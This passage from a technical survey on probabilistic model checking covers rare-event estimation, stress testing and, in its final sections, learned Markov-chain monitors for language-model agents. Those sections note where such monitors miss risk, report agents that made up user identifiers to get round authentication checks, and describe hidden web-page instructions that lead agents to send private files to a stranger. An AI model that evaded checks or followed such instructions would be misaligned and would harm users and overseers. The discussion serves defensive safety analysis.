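where $p$ is the chance that one attempt finds the worst strategy. For $\eta = 0.001$, ten attempts are enough if $p$ is 0.5, but 688 are necessary if $p$ is 0.01. Nobody knows $p$ for a new model, so "probably true" has no definite probability attached to it. In the 75 × 75 robot problem with a limit of 0.99, only some of the five executions found a strategy above the limit, although each made up to ten attempts. The remaining executions returned "probably true" for a false statement.

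### Bounding the error over all strategies

A program can get a real upper bound by estimating the model's transition probabilities instead of evaluating each strategy. Suppose the 30 choices come one after another, with two actions at each and two outcomes per action. There are about a billion strategies but only 60 state-action pairs. The program simulates each pair many times and uses the counts to build an interval MDP, as in the study of the drone in the wind. Solving the interval MDP gives a bound that holds for every strategy, with the stated confidence.

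Errors can add up over the 30 steps, so keeping the total error to at most 0.01 requires estimating each probability to within about 0.00033. By Hoeffding's inequality, with the 5% chance of error divided among the 60 pairs, this takes 35 million samples per pair, or about two billion in total. That is 5,000 times fewer than the ten trillion runs needed to test the strategies one by one.

However, Budde and colleagues note that methods of this kind need memory proportional to the square of the number of states, because they may have to store a probability for every pair. The five robots' ten billion states are therefore as much of an obstacle as before. The program also has to visit every pair often enough. A state that simulated runs rarely reach keeps a wide range, and the upper bound stays high if the worst strategy can steer the system there. The bound is still correct in that case, and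 the engineer can use it to see where more samples would help.

### Assuming that some states are safer

Cleaveland and colleagues reduce the number of choices by using what engineers already believe about the system. Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when a neural network detects it. They assume that being farther away or driving more slowly is never more dangerous. When the model allows several boxes as the car's next state, they delete any box that is safer than another under this assumption, which leaves the nearest and fastest ones.

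They prove that if the assumption holds under every worst-case strategy, this trimming leaves the worst case unchanged. Suppose a worst-case strategy picks the safer box. Switching to the more dangerous one cannot make the system safer, so some worst-case strategy remains after the trimming.

Trimming made exhaustive checking about ten times faster for the car, and up to a hundred times faster for a second system that keeps water tanks from emptying or overflowing. It also makes strategy sampling more effective, because there are fewer harmless strategies to sample. The table gives the lowest collision-avoidance probability that sampling found, averaged over ten trials, so a lower figure is closer to the worst case.

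| Starting distance and speed | Untrimmed, 10 strategies | Trimmed, 10 strategies | Trimmed, 1 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m, 14 m/s | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.962 |
| 130 m, 18 m/s | 0.962 | 0.802 | 0.831 |

For the faster car, one strategy in the trimmed model revealed far more risk in 11 seconds than ten strategies in the untrimmed model did in 603 seconds.

The assumption is not always true, however. Cleaveland and colleagues give an example of a car that travels at 11 m/s, makes one decision per second, and loses 10 m/s each time it detects the obstacle. The detection probability is $1 - d/20$ at a distance of $d$ metres. At 13 metres, the car detects the obstacle with probability 0.35. It is then 2 metres away at 1 m/s and must detect it again, with probability 0.9, so it stops in time with probability

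$$0.35 \times 0.9 = 0.315.$$

At 14 metres, the first detection has a probability of only 0.30. The car then has two more chances, at 3 metres and at 2 metres, which gives

$$0.30 \times (0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.9) \approx 0.296.$$

Starting a metre farther away is slightly more dangerous, because the extra distance makes the crucial first detection less likely.

To see how much such exceptions matter, Cleaveland and colleagues built models small enough that they could try every strategy. The car model had 11,664 strategies, and the lowest probability of avoiding a collision was 0.986. The trimmed model gave 0.990, so it underestimated the worst-case collision probability as 0.010 instead of 0.014. For a single water tank with 1,024 strategies, the trimmed model also overestimated safety, giving 0.303 when the lowest probability of staying within the safe levels was 0.261.

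They still describe the method as conservative in practice, because for the full-size car the trimmed model predicted more collisions than simulated driving produced. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the boxes already make the model pessimistic, which can hide an error from the trimming. The full model can always produce the trimmed model's risk figure, since the trimmed model's worst strategy is also available there, but the figure is an upper bound on the risk only if the ordering holds.

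In the small car model, the assumption held under every strategy for 15 of the 17 pairs of states that the trimming relied on. For the other two, it held under only 50% and 66% of strategies. Cleaveland and colleagues think both pairs lie near points where the controller switches to a different braking force. An engineer could keep all the choices near such points and trim only elsewhere, which would save less computing time but remove the most likely source of error.

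## Rare events and events missing from the model

People use the phrase "rare event" for three different problems. First, a collision may be in the model with a known but tiny probability, which makes it hard to simulate. Faster algorithms help only with this problem. Second, a step leading to the collision may never have occurred in the test data, so nobody knows its probability. Third, the model may leave out the cause of the collision.

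### Tiny probabilities that are known

Suppose the crossing robot gets a better camera, which misses the person with probability 0.01 per reading. If the readings are independent and the person always steps out, the collision probability is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. Exhaustive calculation finds this probability with the same few multiplications as before. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this method can fail because a model has too many states, but not because an event is rare.

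The calculation still has to be precise enough for such small probabilities. Leaving out unlikely states, as described in the previous section, can introduce an error of up to 0.000001, which is as large as the whole answer here. Ragtimer is a tool that builds only part of a model and returns a lower bound, which can be close to the true value or far below it. In the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it proved that one event in a chemical system had a probability of at least $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$, when the true value was $3.06 \times 10^{-7}$. For another system its bound was $2.8 \times 10^{-18}$, which is correct but useless because the true value was $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

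Plain simulation has a harder time. To estimate a probability $p$ to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2}{0.1^2} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

runs. For one in a million, that is 384 million runs, of which about 384 would end in a collision.

Importance splitting reduces this number by dividing the route to the collision into stages. For the robot, the stages are the first, second and third miss, each with probability 0.01. The program simulates many first readings and saves the states in which the camera missed. It starts the next batch of runs from those states, does the same again for the third reading, and multiplies the three fractions. With $N$ runs in each stage, the errors of the three fractions add up, so $N$ has to be three times as large as for a single event of probability 0.01:

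$$N = \frac{1.96^2}{0.1^2} \times 3 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 114{,}000.$$

The total is roughly 340,000 short runs instead of 384 million full ones. The same formula shows how the number of stages affects the work:

| Stages | Probability of completing each stage | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 384 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 0.01 | 340,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 124,000 |

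According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the efficiency of importance splitting depends strongly on where its stages begin and end.

These figures assume that every run entering a stage has the same chance of completing it. Glare breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, only 9% of the approaches with a first miss had glare, but they led to about 90% of the triple misses. If 100 saved states go on to the second stage, the estimate depends mostly on the nine or so with glare.

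Splitting also works only if the system approaches the event gradually. If a short circuit can cause a failure in a single step, the simulation has no intermediate states to save. In the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, two splitting tools fell back on plain simulation for this reason when the most likely failures took only a few steps.

Importance sampling changes the model instead. The program raises the probability of a miss from 0.01 to, say, 0.5, so that one run in eight ends in a collision. It then gives each collision a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$ to correct for the change. The average is still one in a million, but about 2,700 runs give the same 10% precision.

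The estimate can be far too low if the changed model makes only some routes to the event more common. Suppose that one collision in ten comes from missed readings and the rest from brake failures. If the program raises only the miss rate, nearly every simulated collision will come from missed readings, the less important cause. The estimate will settle at about a tenth of the true value, with a narrow confidence interval.

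Andriushchenko and colleagues found errors of this size in practice but do not say what caused them. In a model of three connected queues, an importance-sampling tool estimated the probability that one queue overflows before it empties. Its interval was correct and about a thousand times narrower than most other tools' intervals. The tool then estimated the probability that the same queue overflows within a time limit, whether or not it empties first. The true value was $9.0 \times 10^{-8}$, but after 30 minutes the tool's estimate was $(1.3 \pm 0.5) \times 10^{-8}$. Two splitting tools estimated $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$.

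### Rare events that depend on choices

The worst-case probability of a rare event is harder to estimate because every run needs a strategy. The selection method in the previous section starts with 1,024 strategies and runs each ten times. If the worst of them causes a collision once in a million runs, there is a 99% chance that none of these 10,240 runs will contain a collision. The program then has no basis for deciding which half of the strategies to discard.

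In *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) therefore run importance splitting separately for each sampled strategy. They test this on a database with spare disks, processors and controllers. A repairer can fix only one component at a time, and the model does not specify which one comes next. In the largest version, choosing the next repair at random gives a failure probability of about 12 in a billion. Among 20 sampled strategies, the best gives about 7 in a billion and the worst about 18. Splitting took about four minutes for the random choice and 51 minutes for the 20 strategies, on 240 parallel threads. Plain simulation did not finish in either case within an hour.

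Because the figure of 18 in a billion comes from a sample of strategies, we can use it to prove that the database breaks a limit but not that it meets one.

A splitting run returns a fraction rather than a yes or no, so the Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply. The 2020 tool instead uses an interval based on the normal distribution, a kind that Budde and colleagues later classed as unsound.

For models with random delays, a new exhaustive method can provide the missing bound. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) divides each timer's possible delays into intervals. An interval is drawn at random, and the strategy then chooses the exact delay within it. The result is an ordinary MDP whose maximum is never below the true one.

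Suppose a camera takes between 0 and 10 seconds to restart, with all times equally likely, and a collision follows if it takes more than 4 seconds. The true probability of a collision is 0.6. With four equal intervals, the strategy can pick a delay above 4 seconds in three of them, so the upper bound is 0.75. With ten equal intervals, the upper bound is exactly 0.6. If only the slowest millionth of restarts were dangerous, the last interval would have to cover only about a millionth of the range. Otherwise, the strategy could choose a dangerous delay far too often.

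### Steps that never occurred in the data

All of these methods take the model's probabilities as given. If an event did not occur in $n$ independent trials, the natural estimate of its probability is 0, but the true value could be higher. A probability $p$ produces no events in $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

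This is the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval. (The upper end of the usual two-sided interval is about $3.7/n$.)

The company would need about 30,000 approaches without a collision to show that the delivery robot's collision probability is at most 0.0001. This test is designed so that a robot whose true probability is exactly 0.0001 would pass only 5% of the time. But a robot ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Showing that the probability is at most one in a million would take about three million approaches without a collision.

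Zero counts also occur for events that a model includes. TaxiNet classified none of its 398 test images of an aircraft far to the left of the centre line as showing it to the right, so the model built by Păsăreanu and colleagues gives this mistake a probability of 0. A probability of up to $3/398$, or about 0.75%, is consistent with the data.

The mistake is dangerous because it would usually make the controller turn left, off the taxiway. Suppose the aircraft is far left and heading straight. In the model, the aircraft turns left only if the network reports the position as "on the line" and the heading as "right". The network reported "on the line" for 152 of the 398 images, so the probability of both errors is $0.382 \times 0.021 \approx 0.008$. If the network can also report a position right of the line, with probability 0.0075, the aircraft then turns left whenever the reported heading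 is "straight" or "right". That adds $0.0075 \times 0.696 \approx 0.005$, so the chance of leaving the taxiway at this decision rises from 0.8% to about 1.3%.

Setting the probability of an unobserved error to zero matters more when the computed risk is smaller. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the report "right", which gives an upper bound of about 0.0014 on the probability of that error. In an earlier section, the calculated probability that an aircraft that has just turned left will turn left again was 0.00004. Using the upper bound instead of zero raises this to about 0.0009, roughly 20 times as much.

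Even so, this hardly changes the overall chance of a heading error at the second decision. The aircraft turns left first with a probability of only 0.121, so the increase is about 0.0001, compared with a total of 0.0098. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly found very little difference when they included the unobserved transitions in their confidence analysis of heading errors. Doing so increased the computing time from about 6 seconds to 141, so they left these transitions out of the longer analysis. That was reasonable for this network, because its frequent mistakes with right headings account for most of the risk. If the developers fixed those mistakes, the unobserved transitions could become the largest remaining source of uncertainty.

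Dividing the 5% chance of error among all 34 cells of the TaxiNet matrices, as for the ranges in an interval MDP, raises the bound for the 398 images from 0.75% to 1.6%. More images would lower the bound. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest analysing the network itself to try to prove that it can never make such a mistake.

### Causes that nobody included

The crossing model contains a camera and a pedestrian. It does not contain brakes that fail, a child on a scooter, or a software update that disables the camera. Let $u$ be the probability that something outside the model happens during an approach, and let $p$ be the collision probability in all other approaches. The real collision probability is then between

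$$(1-u)\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-u)\,p + u.$$

With the better camera, $p$ is 0.000001. If $u$ is 0.0001, the real probability could be about 100 times the computed one. The model checker cannot detect this difference because $u$ is not in the model.

Operating records may help a little. If the company has logged 10,000 approaches in which nothing outside the model happened, $u$ is at most about 0.0003 by the $3/n$ rule. But this bound holds only if somebody would have noticed such an event and future conditions resemble past ones.

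An engineer can model this uncertainty as a catch-all disturbance that occurs with probability $u$ during each approach and has a nondeterministically chosen effect. The disturbance can represent any cause, known or unknown, whose effect is among the options. If any effect is allowed, the worst case is an immediate collision, and the maximum collision probability equals the upper limit above. With the original camera and $u = 0.01$, the collision probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, nearly all of which comes from the engineer's assumed value of $u$.

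Limiting the effect of a disturbance gives a more informative answer but covers fewer events. Suppose a disturbance can only spoil one reading, as a leaf on the lens might. The collision probability after a disturbance is then 0.01, and the overall collision probability is $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$. This model covers leaves, insects and brief software faults, but not a brake failure.

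### Strategies that tolerate disturbances

Asking how many disturbances a robot can withstand may be easier than guessing how often they occur. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, describe a drone that can fly to its target by a short route close to some trees or by a longer route. Without wind, the short route always succeeds, but a single gust could push the drone into a tree. On the longer route, the drone can withstand one gust. They argue that a model with a small probability of wind would hide this weakness by averaging, while a model with unlimited adversarial wind would rule out efficient routes unnecessarily.

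In one model, a disturbance replaces the agent's chosen action with another one. The breaking point of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that makes it violate its requirement. Two ways of measuring this number can give very different results.

Suppose the crossing robot has its original camera, the person always steps out, and the requirement is a collision probability of at most 0.05. Each disturbance spoils one reading. With no disturbances the collision probability is 0.001, with one it is 0.01, and with two it is 0.1. The worst-case breaking point is therefore two disturbances.

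The expected breaking point counts the average number of disturbances per approach, and an opponent can keep this low by waiting. It does nothing unless the camera misses the first reading without any help, which happens one time in ten. It then spoils the second reading in 44% of cases, and always spoils the third if the camera has missed the first two. This raises the collision probability to 0.05 with an average of only

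$$0.1 \times 0.44 + 0.05 \approx 0.094$$

disturbances per approach. The average is low because the opponent times its disturbances perfectly. A leaf does not wait for the camera to miss, so for most natural disturbances the worst-case count of 2 is easier to interpret.

Some strategies fail only if the disturbances never stop. For example, a robot that keeps retrying a delivery may fail only if the wind pushes it back every time. For these strategies, Grover and colleagues measure the breaking frequency, which is how often disturbances must occur to cause failure. If a gust is needed at one step in three, the breaking frequency is one third.

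They show that a program can compute the expected breaking point of a given memoryless strategy in polynomial time. Computing the worst-case count can take longer, and finding the most resilient strategy requires solving a stochastic game. To allow for up to $k$ disturbances, the program makes $k+1$ copies of the model, one for each number of disturbances that may still occur. The best strategy may need to remember how many have happened. As with the drone, a resilient strategy may need to take a longer route.

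A breaking point of 2 means that no single disturbance of the listed kind leads to a collision, whatever causes the disturbance. This result does not cover effects that the engineer did not list. To calculate a collision probability, the company would also need to know how often two disturbances occur in one approach.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold. Suppose the robot takes 100 readings of a test target each morning and raises an alarm if 17 or more of them miss it. If the miss rate is still 0.1, a false alarm occurs on about 2% of mornings. If the miss rate has doubled to 0.2, the alarm goes off on about 81% of mornings. Lowering the threshold would catch more faults but cause more false alarms.

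This monitor covers any cause that raises the miss rate at the depot, including causes nobody thought of. It does not cover glare that occurs only at the crossing, or a fault that begins after the morning test. It also cannot detect a change in how pedestrians behave, which would need its own monitor.

The run-time guard for TaxiNet checks every image instead. Its rules come from errors in earlier test images, so it may miss a new kind of error. It also discards 18% of images, and the information in them is lost.

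An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. The TaxiNet model aborts if the guard keeps discarding images, but Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a system could also slow down or notify an operator. The obvious fallback for the delivery robot is to stop. If the robot is still on the pavement, stopping protects against many unmodelled causes, though it makes the delivery late. If the robot is already in the road, stopping could cause a collision with a van, and if the brakes have failed, it cannot stop at all. The engineer therefore has to model the fallback too, starting from every state in which an alarm might occur.

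### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in a detailed simulator, which may contain causes that a small hand-written model leaves out. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Their simulator ran the prototype software itself. They could not see the software's internal state, but they could replay any run exactly by setting the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step.

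The method uses reinforcement learning to choose the seeds. Each simulated run receives a score made up of three parts:

- a reward if the aircraft have a near-collision;
- a penalty equal to their closest distance if they do not;
- the logarithm of the probability density of each random step.

The closest distance guides the search towards a failure. The logarithms sum to the log-likelihood of the whole run, so among runs with a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. The search gradually devotes more runs to opening moves that have led to good scores, while still trying new ones.

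Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first advisory, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when starting to climb. In others, a pilot made a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even less likely in reality than in their simulator, which leaves out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

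They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near-collisions in 25. In some of these, the coordination messages between pairs of aircraft conflicted, and all three received advice to follow the same climb rate. The aircraft then came closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. It could not have appeared in the 2014 model-checking study, because that study's model contained only two aircraft.

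A variant of the method looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older TCAS, running it on 2,700 encounters in each direction and keeping the ten best runs from each encounter. They found 28 runs, from 10 encounters, in which only ACAS X failed, and 39 runs, from 22 encounters, in which only TCAS failed. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

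Plain simulation found no near-collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time, the search did find near-collisions, and it found more as the time increased.

The search steers the aircraft into danger, so the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters do not mean that 18% of encounters end in one. The likelihood of the best run also understates the failure probability, because it covers only one way to fail. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, thousands of slightly less likely failures may have a far higher total probability.

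For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues say that it is uncertain whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed one. The $3/n$ rule needs independent runs drawn with the model's own probabilities, but the search chooses each run using earlier scores. Most of its runs may explore one kind of near miss, with hardly any testing the manoeuvres that lead to a real failure. A failed search of 2,000 runs therefore doesn't show that the near-collision probability is at most 0.0015. Getting a bound requires plain simulations as well. Three million independent runs without a near-collision would show that its probability in the simulator is at most about one in a million. Even that result would not cover near-collisions caused by sensor errors, because Lee and colleagues' simulator gave the aircraft noiseless sensors.

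## Checking language-model agents with learned Markov models

For every model so far, an engineer could write down the possible moves and then measure, bound or leave open their probabilities. That is much harder for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads a task, calls tools such as a web browser or a file editor, and uses their output to decide what to do next. An engineer cannot tell from the code around the language model how often the agent will delete the wrong file. The language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but these probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a Markov chain built from them would have far more states than any computer could store. Researchers therefore estimate a much smaller chain from recordings of the agent at work.

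Few researchers have tried this so far. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour for such agents, and only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model of this kind. This slightly understates the amount of work, because when they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten earlier papers that met their criteria but were missing from the review, including one on a similar tool, AgentGuard.

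### From recorded runs to an alert

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that warns of unsafe behaviour before it happens. (The paper first appeared in August 2025 as *Pro2Guard*.) Their main example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. An expert picks a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of answers is a symbolic state. With $n$ statements there are at most $2^n$ states, and the expert rules out impossible ones.
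2. The program translates recorded runs into sequences of symbolic states and counts the transitions. In the example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on, agent in kitchen", which gives a probability of 0.168.
3. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state, with the query `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and raises an alert if it is below a threshold $\theta$.

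Suppose the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability of staying safe is 0.86, and $\theta$ is 0.9. The monitor then adds a warning to the agent's prompt, with the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent can ignore the warning. In a stricter mode, the monitor stops the agent instead.

Many transitions never occur in the recordings. To avoid giving them a probability of zero, the program normally adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has three possible successors and 30 recorded visits, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of $1/33$, or about 3%. With only two recorded visits, it gets $1/5$, or 20%. In rarely visited states, the probabilities therefore come mostly from this correction rather than from the agent's behaviour.

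### Warnings on the road

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules. The method still applies, although Apollo is not a language-model agent, because it requires only a record of what a system did. They learned each chain from 30 runs and compared the monitor's warnings with those of REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. For rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, they added a countdown to the state.

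The table gives the average warning time in seconds before a violation.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, most cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light, second | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, first | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision, second | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
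| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 100% | Not given |

ProbGuard warned of every violation at every threshold. But at $\theta = 0.7$ it also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the warning time of 38.66 seconds has little value. At $\theta = 0.5$, the false-alarm rate was still 75%. Only the results for $\theta = 0.3$ are useful. Warning times at that threshold range from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and the shortest is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation. ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's most cautious setting in two scenarios and later in three. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, it is unclear which monitor is better.

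### Warnings in the kitchen

The household tests used a real language-model agent in a simulated home. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well behind the best ones. Wang and colleagues again recorded 30 runs per task. The last two columns of the table below compare each setting with the agent without a monitor.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
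|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Cancelling 82% of runs at random before they started would reduce both unsafe runs and completed tasks by 82%. The strictest version of ProbGuard also reduces completed tasks by 82%, but it prevents 94% of unsafe runs. Its predictions therefore help, but most of the reduction in unsafe runs comes from stopping so many runs.

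Warning the agent works much better, because the agent can turn off the stove and carry on. But it is hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from the Markov chain, because Wang and colleagues do not report a test in which the agent gets a safety reminder at every step, whatever the computed risk. They also give no false-alarm rate for the household agent. They compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a monitor that applies fixed rules to each action, and report that ProbGuard used 12% less text from the language model, but they give no figures comparing the two on safety.

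### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With enough runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the computed probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true probability. The 95% and the 0.1 are both adjustable.

For the household agent, this takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. The same guarantee is infeasible for driving, where the car stays in the same symbolic state more than 99.9% of the time and tiny errors in the rare transitions can greatly change the result. Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee for driving, which covers only the requirement being monitored and takes 185 to 1,016 runs.

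They recorded 30 runs in each case, so neither guarantee applies to the results above. They acknowledge this and describe the tests as a check of whether the monitor is useful with little data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.25 for a single probability estimated from 30 independent runs. Even a margin of 0.1 would leave the stove alert in doubt, because 0.86 is within 0.1 of the threshold.

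The 30 runs may also contain less information than 30 independent ones. The household agent used a temperature of 0, which makes the language model always choose its most likely next word, so repeated runs of a task may be nearly identical.

More runs would fix these problems, but the guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves as a Markov chain over the chosen symbolic states. Wang and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

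### One state, two histories

A language-model agent can base its next action on anything in a long record of instructions, tool outputs and its own notes, but a symbolic state reduces that record to a few yes-or-no answers.

Suppose the delivery company has an agent that deletes old camera recordings but must keep any that show an accident. Two kinds of run reach the same symbolic state, "deletion approved, one batch left". In the first, the agent has just read the list of accident recordings, and the risk of deleting one of them is 1%. In the second, it read the list hours ago, the text has since dropped out of its working memory, and the risk is 20%.

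If the recorded runs contain equal numbers of both, the learned risk is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.105.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor raises an alert whenever the risk is above 10%, so it interrupts every run, even the nearly safe ones. If four runs in five have the fresh list, the learned risk is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.048$, and the monitor never raises an alert, even on runs where the risk is 20%. The average correctly predicts how many accident recordings the company will lose over many runs, provided the mix stays the same. But the monitor has to judge each run separately, and the average is too high for runs with a 1% risk and too low for runs with a 20% risk. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not fix this problem.

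As with glare on the robot's camera, the average also gives wrong answers over several steps. Suppose the agent deletes ten batches in a run, the two histories are equally common, and the risk is the same for every batch in a run. The chance that all ten go well is $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.51$, but the chain gives $0.895^{10} \approx 0.33$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that treating repeated trials as independent when they share a hidden condition always understates the chance that all succeed and overstates the chance that at least one does.

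As with glare, the remedy is to add the hidden condition to the state, here as the statement "the list is still in working memory". But someone has to think of the condition, and with many such statements, most of the resulting states would never appear in 30 runs.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also gives two checks for whether recorded runs fit a Markov chain. One compares how many steps successful runs take in the recordings and in the chain. The other tests whether also using the previous state improves prediction of the next one, with a penalty for the extra parameters. In 15 sets of artificial runs where the previous state did matter, only the second check detected the problem, and it did so in all 15. Both checks accepted all 30 sets that came from a true Markov chain. However, the paper has no results on recordings of real agents, and the second check looks back only one extra step,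 so it could easily miss the effect of a list that the agent read hours ago.

### Learning the model while the agent runs

ProbGuard's Markov chain stays fixed once the agent is in use, whereas *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates an MDP as the agent works and regularly checks it with Storm. The developer has to define the MDP's states by hand. Its actions are the agent's tool calls, and its probabilities describe the outcomes of those calls, such as whether a test passes. Koohestani demonstrates this on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools, but gives no figures for detected failures or false alarms.

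A follow-up by Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), *TriCEGAR*, learns the states from recorded runs. It builds a decision tree of questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, and picks the questions that best predict the next tool call. This would not help with the camera recordings, because the next call is "delete" in both histories and the questions are not chosen to separate situations that differ only in risk.

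Koohestani and colleagues tested the system on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. The system flags runs that are very unlikely under the learned model. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms for the second kind. They suggest that some states were too general. They plan to split such states automatically but have not built this yet.

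The probability of failure in an MDP depends on how the choices are made. TriCEGAR can warn the user when the *minimum* probability of failure is above a limit. Suppose a coding agent's changes fail 2% of the time if it tests them before submitting, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the agent skips the test in three cases out of four, it fails with probability $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.305$. The minimum is 0.02, the probability of failure if the agent always tests. A warning based on the minimum therefore comes only when even the best choices would put the probability of failure above the limit. The maximum, 0.4, is more cautious, but it can also be too low because TriCEGAR leaves out transitions that have not occurred yet.

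### New versions, hostile text and other agents

The learned probabilities describe one language model with one prompt and one set of tools. If the company installs a new version, the old counts may be wrong. Suppose an agent made a certain mistake in 20 of 1,000 recorded steps, and the new version makes it 20% of the time. After 100 more steps, with about 20 more mistakes, the combined estimate is only $40/1100 \approx 3.6\%$. Discarding the old counts at every update avoids this underestimate but leaves the monitor with almost no data at first.

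Adding a monitor can change the agent's behaviour too. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a filter blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handle customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get round authentication checks. A Markov chain learned from runs without the filter might not include this behaviour.

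A tool's output, such as a web page, may contain hidden instructions that make an agent send private files to a stranger. The share of recorded pages with such instructions poorly predicts how often they will appear in future, because attackers choose where to put them and can react to the defences. A nondeterministic choice or a stochastic game would represent an attacker better than a learned frequency. Koohestani leaves games, including those between several agents, to future work.

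Dantas and colleagues list multi-agent systems as an open problem because checking each agent separately misses collusion and failures that spread from one agent to another. If failures spread, multiplying the agents' separate failure probabilities understates how often several fail together.

Dependence between the safety checks on a single agent also matters. Suppose two filters look for private data in outgoing messages and each misses 5% of it. Together they miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but 5% if they miss the same messages. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper limits on the probability of breaking a security policy that hold for every possible correlation. On standard tests for agents that use tools or a command line, their method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier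 ones. The limit still depends on each filter's failure rate, and an attacker who can test messages in advance may find many that both filters miss.
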